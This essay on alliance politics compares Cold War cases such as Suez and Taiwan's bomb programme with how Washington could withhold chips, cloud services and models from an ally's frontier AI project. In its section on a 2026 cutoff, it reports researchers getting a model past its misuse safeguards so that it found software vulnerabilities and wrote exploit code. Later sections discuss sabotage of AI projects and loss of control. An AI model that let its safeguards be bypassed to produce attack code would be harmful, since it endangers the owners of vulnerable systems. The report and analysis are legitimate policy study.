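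South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976 and suspended the wider programme that December. It is hard to say which threat mattered most. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* states that the United States threatened to break the alliance, especially over South Korea's conduct after 1975, which supports Gerzhoy's argument. But the memorandum of November 1975 shows that officials first turned to money and technology as leverage, as Lanoszka recommends. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* offers another interpretation, in which Park was willing to stop in return for compensation and delayed his decision while he bargained for it.

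The success was also incomplete. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and fears that the country would seek nuclear weapons returned. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but Lanoszka notes that South Korea was still violating nuclear safeguards in the early 1980s. He concludes that it is easier to deter an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it once it has begun.

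### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan was even more dependent on the United States, which watched it more closely. President Richard Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972, and the Americans had particular reason to worry that a Taiwanese bomb could wreck his attempt to improve relations with China. Of these cases, Taiwan's is the closest to that of an ally whose strategic technology both alarms a rival and interferes with the patron's plans for that rival.

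*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes years of American complaints and Taiwanese promises. In November 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister said his government had dropped the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. By 1976 the Americans had evidence of a secret effort to acquire the technology. They protested, and Taiwan promised not to "engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Inspectors found more suspicious work the next year. In 1978 they saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and Washington protested again.

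Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's leader, complained that the United States was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He accepted this treatment because he needed American protection, but he could not entirely rely on it. In December 1978, three months after extracting a further promise that Taiwan would not build nuclear weapons, the United States announced that it would recognise the government in Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan, though it continued to sell Taiwan arms. Giving up its nuclear weapons programme had not saved Taiwan's treaty, because the United States wanted better relations with China for its own reasons.

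The CIA had meanwhile recruited agents in Taiwan's nuclear institute. One of them was apparently Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director, who disappeared with his family in January 1988. American officials then found a facility that could have separated plutonium. They made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down its largest research reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the shutdown that March, citing the New York Times and naming Chang as the informant. Stopping the programme had taken some fifteen years of inspections, spying and repeated threats, even though Taiwan was one of America's most vulnerable allies.

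### Britain in the Falklands

The Falklands War of 1982 is a good comparison with Suez because it involved the same patron, the United States, and the same ally, Britain. On 2 April Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. According to the State Department, the dispute had until then been of only peripheral interest to the United States. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, quickly sent a naval force to recover the islands. She kept Washington informed but did not ask its permission.

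President Ronald Reagan was at first unsure how far to support Thatcher. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to negotiate a settlement. Reagan wrote to Haig that it would be hard to find a compromise that gave "Maggie enough to carry on" and was also fair to Latin America, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The Herald reports that on 21 April Haig told the British ambassador he intended to warn Argentina of a British landing on South Georgia, another of the occupied islands.

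At the end of April, after the talks failed, Haig announced that the United States supported Britain and would suspend aid to Argentina. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had been helping the British since well before that. John Lehman, then the navy secretary, later said that he and Weinberger had agreed to lend Britain the USS *Iwo Jima*, an amphibious warship, if the British lost an aircraft carrier (History News Network, *Reagan readied U.S. warship for '82 Falklands war*).

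In mid-May Britain formally asked for Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, which American forces were short of themselves. The Joint Chiefs' figures, attached to the *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Iklé)*, show that American forces had 9,073, only 59 per cent of the number they thought they required. Supporting Britain also hurt the United States diplomatically, since most Latin American countries regarded it as a betrayal of a 1947 pact for the defence of the Americas, according to *How did the Reagan Administration react to the Falklands War*.

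Reagan supported Britain over the Falklands even though this risked angering a whole region, a risk Eisenhower had refused to take over Suez. Argentina had attacked British territory, and the UN Security Council had told it to withdraw, so Thatcher had a far better case than Eden. There was also less risk of driving a large part of the world towards Moscow. Britain still depended on the United States, and its forces used an American-run airfield on Ascension Island on the way south, so Washington could have made the campaign much harder.

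The United States helped Britain in the Falklands War even though the North Atlantic Treaty did not require it to, since the islands lay outside the area the treaty covered. A patron may therefore help with a venture it never promised to support, and Suez does not show that Washington abandons its allies whenever they fight outside that area.

### Israel's raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli pilots in American-made aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Israelis had complained to Washington about the reactor but gave no warning of the raid. The Reagan administration did not want Iraq to have a bomb, but it was trying to improve its relations with Arab governments.

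The United States had plenty of leverage over Israel because it gave the country aid and sold it the aircraft, but it used little of that leverage. Washington continued the aid, though it delayed some fighter deliveries until August and voted for a Security Council resolution that condemned the raid without imposing sanctions.

Reagan had less reason than Eisenhower to apply pressure, because Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was over before he could object. Eisenhower could demand that British troops leave Egypt, but punishing Israel could not undo the destruction of the reactor and could only have discouraged another raid. Israel's supporters in Congress and Reagan's own sympathy for the country may also explain the mild response, so it is hard to know how much the timing mattered. Osirak is also a limited parallel for an AI project under threat, because the ally carried out the strike.

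### Comparing the cases

| Case | American interest | American leverage | Was Washington consulted? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Strongly against: it feared losing Arab and other new nations to Moscow | Dollars and oil | No: its allies hid the plan | Forced a withdrawal but defended its allies' territory |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Strongly against: it feared for regional stability | Reactor credits, technology and military protection | No: it discovered the programme | Applied quiet pressure with other suppliers |
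| Taiwan, 1973–88 | Strongly against: it wanted better relations with China | Nuclear cooperation and military protection | No: it discovered the programme | Inspected, protested and finally shut the reactor |
| Osirak, 1981 | Mixed | Aircraft and aid | No warning of the raid | Condemned it and delayed some aircraft |
| Falklands, 1982 | Mixed at first, then in favour | Missiles, intelligence and an airfield | Informed, but not asked for permission | Tried to mediate, then helped Britain |

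American interests explain the differences between the five cases better than leverage or secrecy. Washington applied serious pressure where it strongly opposed what the ally was doing and the ally had not finished. Leverage cannot explain the differences, because Washington had a great deal of it in all five cases. Secrecy cannot explain them either, because Israel surprised Washington over Osirak just as Britain, France and Israel had over Suez, and Washington treated it much more gently.

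Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to judge an interest as strong just because the patron acted on it. The Taiwanese case is more convincing because American officials were worried about a Taiwanese bomb in 1972, before most of the confrontations. Eisenhower's letters from the summer of 1956 provide similar evidence for Suez.

During the Suez Crisis, Eisenhower never threatened to stop defending Britain itself. But American protection became part of the bargaining over South Korea's weapons programme, which was meant to reduce the country's dependence on that protection. An ally that wants frontier AI so that it can rely less on Washington could face the same threat.

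### Ventures that leave no trace

These cases are also ones that people happened to hear about, and the same behaviour can make a patron look weak or ruthless depending on which cases become known. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, American allies consider 100 ventures that Washington dislikes. A private warning ends 80 of them. Of the other 20, Washington forces five to stop and tolerates 15. A historian who knows only about those 20 will conclude that Washington gets its way a quarter of the time, although it did so in 85 cases out of 100. If only the five open confrontations became famous, readers would think that Washington always wins, usually by force.

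This is a *selection problem*, because the cases available for study differ from the missing ones. Britain's decision not to seize Abadan in 1951 is much less famous than its decision to invade Egypt five years later, although American opposition mattered in both. Some ventures end even earlier, because an ally guesses what its patron will say and never asks. Pressman counts this anticipated pressure as a form of restraint, but a historian would have trouble finding a record of it.

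The allies that do go ahead are also unusual. Miller asks why any ally would start a nuclear programme if it could foresee American coercion. It might hope to keep the programme secret, or to trade it for more American support. He suggests that West Germany may not have expected such harsh pressure, because Washington had no reputation for enforcing nuclear restraint until the 1970s. Eden's ministers made a similar mistake when they assumed the Americans would complain but go along. Famous confrontations are therefore likely to involve allies that misjudged their patron, which makes them a poor guide to how a patron treats an ally that asks first.

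Researchers can reduce the problem by starting with a list of all allies instead of a list of crises, as Gerzhoy did when he counted 27 American clients. But the list doesn't show why 15 of them did not pursue nuclear weapons. They may have felt safe, feared American punishment or had no interest in the bomb. Lanoszka says that Miller credits the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan with deterring later programmes, but he is sceptical. Washington acted quietly in both cases to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have learned much from them.

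Burr published the documents on Taiwan about thirty years after the events and those on South Korea about forty years after. If an American ally has already given up plans for a frontier AI project after a private warning, the public may not find out for just as long.

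## What the United States could withhold from an ally's AI project

A private warning works only if the patron has something the ally needs. In 1956 Britain needed dollars and oil. An ally that wants to build a frontier AI system needs advanced chips, data centres, software and skilled people, and its engineers will probably use existing AI models to write much of the code. American companies supply a large part of this, and American law gives the government several ways to stop them from supplying it.

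A cutoff would disrupt what an ally rents sooner than what it owns. Chips already in a Polish data centre would keep working if Washington stopped selling chips to Poland, but an American company can switch off a rented AI model within hours. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that train large AI systems, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US Commerce Department controls their export through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which can require a licence for a sale and then refuse to grant one. The bureau's Export Administration Regulations also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can block a shipment that never passes through the United States.

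Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt an ally only gradually if it had already received its chips, but an ally still waiting for them might never start. If the first ally started level with an American competitor that doubled its computing power every year, after two years it would have a quarter as much as the competitor, even with all its chips still working. It would have fallen behind, but it might have finished the system it was training before then.

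Few American allies make advanced chips, so losing access to chipmaking equipment would not soon affect most of them. South Korea and Japan, which have large chip industries, would suffer earlier because the machines need spare parts and visits from the makers' engineers. The Commerce Department has regularly restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China by writing privately to exporters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

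### Cloud computing, models, updates and staff

Instead of buying chips, an ally can rent computing power, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The European Union gets 70 per cent of its cloud computing from companies outside the EU, according to official European figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). If a provider closed an AI project's account, training would stop at once. The project would also lose its partly trained model unless it had saved copies elsewhere.

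The American government's legal power over cloud services is less clear than its power over chips. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The Treasury could also use sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Sanctioning an ally's AI laboratory would normally mean declaring that the ally's conduct had created a national emergency.

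Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their best models on machines they control, so a customer never holds a copy. Software that the ally has installed is safer because it keeps working without updates, though it gradually becomes less secure and less compatible with new equipment. But hosting a system locally is not enough if it relies on a service the supplier can shut down, as the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, argued in Fortune (2026). He has an interest in saying so, since his company sells systems that customers can run themselves.

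Export law also applies to people. If a company in the United States gives a foreign employee controlled technology, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export". Washington could use this rule to keep an ally's citizens away from the inner workings of American models. Since 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and it could try a similar rule for Americans helping an ally's AI project. But it can't take back what people already know, and researchers shut out of American laboratories might go home and join the project.

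The times in the last column are rough estimates, and only the one for frontier models comes from an actual cutoff of allied users.

| Input | Main suppliers | American power | What the ally keeps | When a cutoff would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia, TSMC | Export licences | Chips already delivered | After a year or more, but at once if the ally is awaiting delivery |
| Chipmaking equipment | American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers | Export licences and pressure on other governments | Installed machines | Months for an ally that makes chips, years for others |
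| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Sanctions, and perhaps export controls | Copies saved elsewhere | Hours or days |
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Export controls of doubtful legality | Earlier results and any models it runs itself | Hours |
| Software updates | Nvidia and other technology companies | Export licences | Installed versions | Weeks or months |
| Skilled staff | American companies and universities | Deemed-export rule, licences and visas | Its own experts | Days for staff in American laboratories, months for the project |

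### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, released two new versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking, and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others.

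Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company had to end access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

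Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that the result could work as a cyber weapon. He also said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

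Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, and that no company could release a new model if the government withdrew models over every flaw like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process under a statute. Later it tested whether other models could write the code from the Amazon report. All the models it tested could, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so the order had denied foreigners an ability they could get from China.

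On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to restore access for Anthropic's other Mythos partners, including foreign ones. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

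Anthropic had made concessions to get the restrictions lifted. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, along with computing power to test them. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

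### A fast order on weak legal ground

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

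Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore had no formal say in an order that cut off every ally. In 1956, Eisenhower and Dulles discussed the pressure on Britain themselves.

The legal case was weak. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a small group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. It was also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counted as an export, because the user of a rented model sees only its answers and never receives its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably respond that a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own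 model on those answers, a technique called distillation. But BIS has previously said that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it.

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours of receiving the letter. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An order of doubtful legality can thus cause damage before a judge rules on it.

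### Carney, Macron and the G7

The G7 met in France three days after the cutoff. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said he understood why the Americans took the risks seriously and that nobody had done anything wrong, paNOW reported. But he thought it would be a mistake for countries not to diversify, because it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, a former central banker, also drew a parallel with the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

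Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was more critical. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He made what he called a forceful plea for the Americans to share their best AI. He warned that American companies might lose value if their government could turn off access, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry.

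G7 governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, broader access to advanced models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for close coordination with Washington.

Some of the alarm was out of proportion to the immediate harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable, but they had been able to use it for only three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Allied politicians worried that Washington could do the same to a system their countries had come to depend on. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about this dependence "but never really felt" it.

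### Capacity without intent

The episode showed that Washington could cut off its allies, but it is poor evidence that Washington would do so to stop an allied AI project. The order applied to a British hospital and a Chinese company alike, and in practice affected Americans too, so it was not targeted at such a project.

No allied government could have ended the cutoff by changing its policy. In 1956 George Humphrey told Macmillan what Britain had to do to get its money, but in 2026 only Anthropic had anything to concede. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the cutoff order. Some observers suspected a vendetta, while the government said it was worried about hacking, and neither explanation has much to do with alliances.

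A later order could target only customers in one country. That would be easier to carry out, because companies usually know which country a business customer is in, while Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. It would also spare most Americans.

Losing access to an American model would probably not stop an ally's frontier project, since the project exists to build its own model. Its engineers would work more slowly without the best American assistant, but losing their cloud provider or next delivery of chips would do much more harm.

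### The chip rule of January 2025

Washington had come closer to limiting allied projects 17 months earlier, on 13 January 2025. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips, but eighteen countries would have kept unrestricted access. According to PolicyRisk, most others would have had fixed national allocations for 2025 to 2027, apart from those under tighter controls, such as China.

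Poland and the three Baltic states, all NATO members, were not among the 18. Three days earlier, on 10 January, Poland's government had announced plans to become a European leader in AI, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025). The United States was committed to defending all four countries' territory while preparing to limit how much AI computing power they could buy. The rule divided countries into broad groups, so it is not evidence that Washington objected to Poland's plans in particular.

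The caps never took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). (Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, but the announcement came nearly four months later.) Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The decision to rescind the rule seemed to contradict that prediction, but the Anthropic order later gave it some support.

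A standing licence requirement lets officials put pressure on an ally by doing nothing. If Poland had used up its allocation and needed more chips, Washington could have left the application unanswered without announcing a sanction. Humphrey had the same advantage in 1956, when he only had to refuse Britain a loan. Without a licence requirement, officials have to take a visible step against an ally or write privately to its suppliers.

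### Pax Silica and the reported letter

The Trump administration has also tried to influence allies by offering them membership in Pax Silica, a partnership it launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals and to counter China's AI development. About two dozen countries, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, had joined by August 2026.

That month Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 partner countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. Under the draft, they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Members of the American initiative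 would share in AI investment opportunities, but would lose their place if they joined the Chinese one. Only Kazakhstan, an important source of critical minerals, then belonged to both.

This was a much milder threat than Humphrey's. A country that chose China would lose the benefits of membership, but the report does not mention cutting off chips or cloud services. The letter's condition also concerned diplomatic initiatives, so an ally could build its own frontier system without breaking it. But if American officials came to see such a project as disloyal, they could make membership depend on stopping it.

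### What allies could withhold in return

Some allies have leverage of their own. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's AI chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips require. If the Netherlands or South Korea stopped these exports, American AI companies would eventually run short of chips.

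The threat has limits. Lithography machines already in factories would keep working for a time, as would chips already in an ally's data centres. ASML also depends on American parts, including light sources from San Diego, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 under American pressure. So far Washington has had more influence over ASML's exports than the Netherlands has gained over Washington through ASML. An ally such as Poland or Canada would also have to persuade the Dutch to risk their most valuable technology company for another country's project.

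*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, leave the United States with less to withhold, though they do not hurt it. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy on the ally's own machines, and the ally could use one as an assistant or as the starting point for its own system. It would still need chips to run the model, and in June 2026 France's Mistral, the strongest European developer, lagged behind its American competitors. Many of the cheap alternatives are Chinese, and relying on them could cause trouble with Washington.

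Allies' most practical counter-leverage may be commercial. American AI companies want foreign customers, and those customers will hesitate to build their businesses on a product they could suddenly lose. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement of the Anthropic dispute, partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Allied governments did not need to organise a boycott to create that worry. American laboratories also employ many foreign researchers. An order that bars them from the models they work on slows the laboratories down and may remove the staff who could fix the security problem that prompted the order.

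### Faster than the run on the pound

The 2026 cutoff took effect far faster than the pressure on sterling. Anthropic's customers lost their models the same evening, while Macmillan had weeks to look for help. But speed alone does not make a threat effective. Britain stood to lose the value of its currency and its ability to pay for oil, which mattered much more to most ministers than a stretch of the canal. A government would give up a project it considered vital only if it feared a comparable loss, such as losing the cloud services that its banks and hospitals use. Washington could probably cause that much damage, but doing so would also ruin the reputation of its own technology companies.

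Withholding chips would more closely resemble the pressure on sterling. It would work gradually and quietly, and Washington could let the ally decide how long to hold out. But the chip market has no equivalent of the panic of November 1956, when each sale of pounds made the next more likely. An ally with a large stock of chips could predict fairly well how long they would remain useful, though investors and staff might still leave early if they expected the project to fail.

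The damage from withholding chips would also be harder to undo. Once Britain had agreed to leave Egypt, a single IMF loan brought in about twice what its reserves had lost in November. Fable came back a day after the government lifted its controls. But if an ally went without new chips for a year and then received them all at once, its competitors would still have had that year to train better systems.

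## Does Suez show that a patron would abandon an ally's AI project?

Washington could make an ally's frontier AI project very difficult by withholding chips or cloud services. Whether it would also stand aside while a rival attacked the project is a separate question, and anyone who reasons from Suez can easily run the two together. The argument would go like this:

1. A patron undercuts an ally's venture when the venture conflicts with the patron's strategy, risks a clash with a rival and depends on things the patron controls.
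2. An ally's frontier AI project could meet all three conditions.
3. So the patron would not shield the project from a rival's strike.

The claims about patrons and about AI projects are both plausible, with some corrections, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A patron can refuse to support a project and still refuse to let anyone bomb it. Most writing on AI sabotage is about the United States and China, so much of what follows about allies is inferred from it.

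### Whether patrons undercut such ventures

Eisenhower undercut the Suez operation mainly because it conflicted with his strategy in the Arab world. The danger of a clash with Moscow mattered less than proponents of the argument assume. In July, more than three months before Bulganin sent his letters, Eisenhower had told Eden that he opposed an attack. Taiwan is better evidence that a patron will restrain an ally to protect its own relations with a rival, since American officials feared that a Taiwanese nuclear bomb would spoil their opening to China.

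Dependence on the patron also had a different role at Suez from the one it has in the argument. Britain's need for dollars allowed Eisenhower to act against the invasion, but it wasn't why he opposed it. In the 1982 Falklands War, Britain relied on American missiles and an American-run airfield, and Reagan let it have both. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor with American-made aircraft, Reagan did little more than delay the next delivery.

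The history supports only the narrower claim that a patron will probably try to stop an ally's unfinished venture if it strongly dislikes it, and is more likely to succeed if it controls something the ally needs. An AI system in training is unfinished, so American pressure could still make a difference, as it could not after the raid on Osirak, which was already over.

But Washington did not punish an ally in any of these cases by letting a rival attack its territory. Taiwan came closest to losing protection altogether, but Washington ended their treaty because it wanted relations with Beijing, and Taiwan had already promised to give up the bomb by then.

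### An American strategy of dominance

How an ally's project would conflict with American strategy depends on what that strategy is. The Trump administration has said that it wants "global AI dominance", and Trump has used the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a racing country as one that tries to avoid anything that slows its own work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and tries to slow its competitors. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper argues that racing is a mistake, but its definition leaves unclear whether an ally with its own frontier project is a teammate or a competitor.

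American policy documents suggest that the United States would see an ally with a frontier AI project as a teammate. The AI Action Plan of 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But the reason people want to win also gives Washington grounds to see the ally as a rival. They think the first country with AGI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. If they are right, an ally that got there first could dominate the United States. Washington might trust Britain or Japan with that power more than it would trust China, but it would surely prefer not to have to trust any other country with it.

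An ally's project could also cause friction for more ordinary reasons. It would compete with American companies for chips, engineers and customers, and Chinese spies might find its laboratories easier to steal from. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026 that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would go on doing so. He was probably not thinking of America's allies, but "all others" includes them.

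### An American strategy of pacing

In 2026 many people in the AI industry asked Washington for nearly the opposite policy. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asking the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

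Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposed a general pause but wanted laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, who was advising Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture".

These are proposals for laws on American laboratories, and Washington has no agreement with Beijing to pace AI. But suppose a later president made one, which Rendall and colleagues would probably welcome, since they urge the United States to cooperate with China on safety. If both countries waited 90 days between generations of models and a laboratory in an allied country did not, the laboratory would gain 360 days on them over four generations. China would ask why it should wait when a country under American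 protection, probably using American-designed chips, did not. It might suspect that the United States was using its ally to get around the agreement.

The ally's project could conflict with either American strategy, but Washington's view of a Chinese attack on it would probably depend on which one it was pursuing. A government seeking dominance would want the project to stay behind its own or merge with it, but would still be reluctant to let China destroy computers in an allied country, since that would shift the balance of power towards China. A government that had agreed with China on a pace for AI development would want the project to stop, and so would China.

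Pacing is therefore the more dangerous strategy for an ally that refuses to go along with it. In the extreme case, the patron might have agreed to the strike beforehand. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Yudkowsky wanted signatories to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country that had not signed, and that country could be an ally of the United States.

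Washington could also choose a strategy that an ally's project would hardly conflict with. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries build, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A government following this strategy might even find a second source of advanced AI in a friendly country useful.

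### Whether an ally could build a project worth striking

For now, an ally would struggle to build an AI project that conflicted seriously with anyone's strategy. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, think Europe cannot compete at the frontier. They cite an estimate that Europe would need $300 billion and ten years to build its own complete set of digital technology.

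A smaller European effort has already run late. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, has invented characters but uses real events for the period before it was written. It reports that France, Germany and the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 and planned to set up a well-funded research organisation by the end of March 2026, but missed that deadline. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round that same March.

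A rival has little reason to attack a project that is years behind. A project close to the frontier probably depends on a large supply of American-designed chips, so Washington could have stopped it earlier. The argument from Suez applies only to a project advanced enough to frighten China and objectionable enough to annoy Washington. Such a project could therefore exist only if Washington had tolerated it for some time or changed its strategy after the ally had started.

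This leverage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. More countries could then build frightening systems, and the United States would have less to withhold from them. Washington would find it harder to stop an ally quietly and would more often have to decide whether to defend that ally.

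### Whether a rival would strike at all

The argument also assumes that a rival would be willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think it would be, and they defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect the crisis to come when AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. A small lead could then grow very quickly, or the developers could lose control.

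They also think an attack would be feasible. Data centres for frontier AI are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

They write that if a state began a recursion, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned", because a loss of control would threaten them as well. They do not discuss what those allies would do. But on this view, the United States could share a rival's fear of an allied project. It had no such fear at Suez, where Eisenhower thought the invasion was foolish and damaging but didn't think it might accidentally kill Americans.

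Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would behave this way. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government may never reach a point where the next small improvement justifies an attack. It may also be unable to see what the other side is doing. If it does attack, the victim can rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. Most people also regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

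The attacker would also have to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Abecassis agrees that MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a clear line for rivals to watch for. He also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. A delay may be too small a penalty to deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world.

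Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it does when the United States refuses to say which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for small warning attacks before large ones. They accept that a rival might strike too early on bad intelligence, but think the race creates that danger whether or not anyone adopts their proposals.

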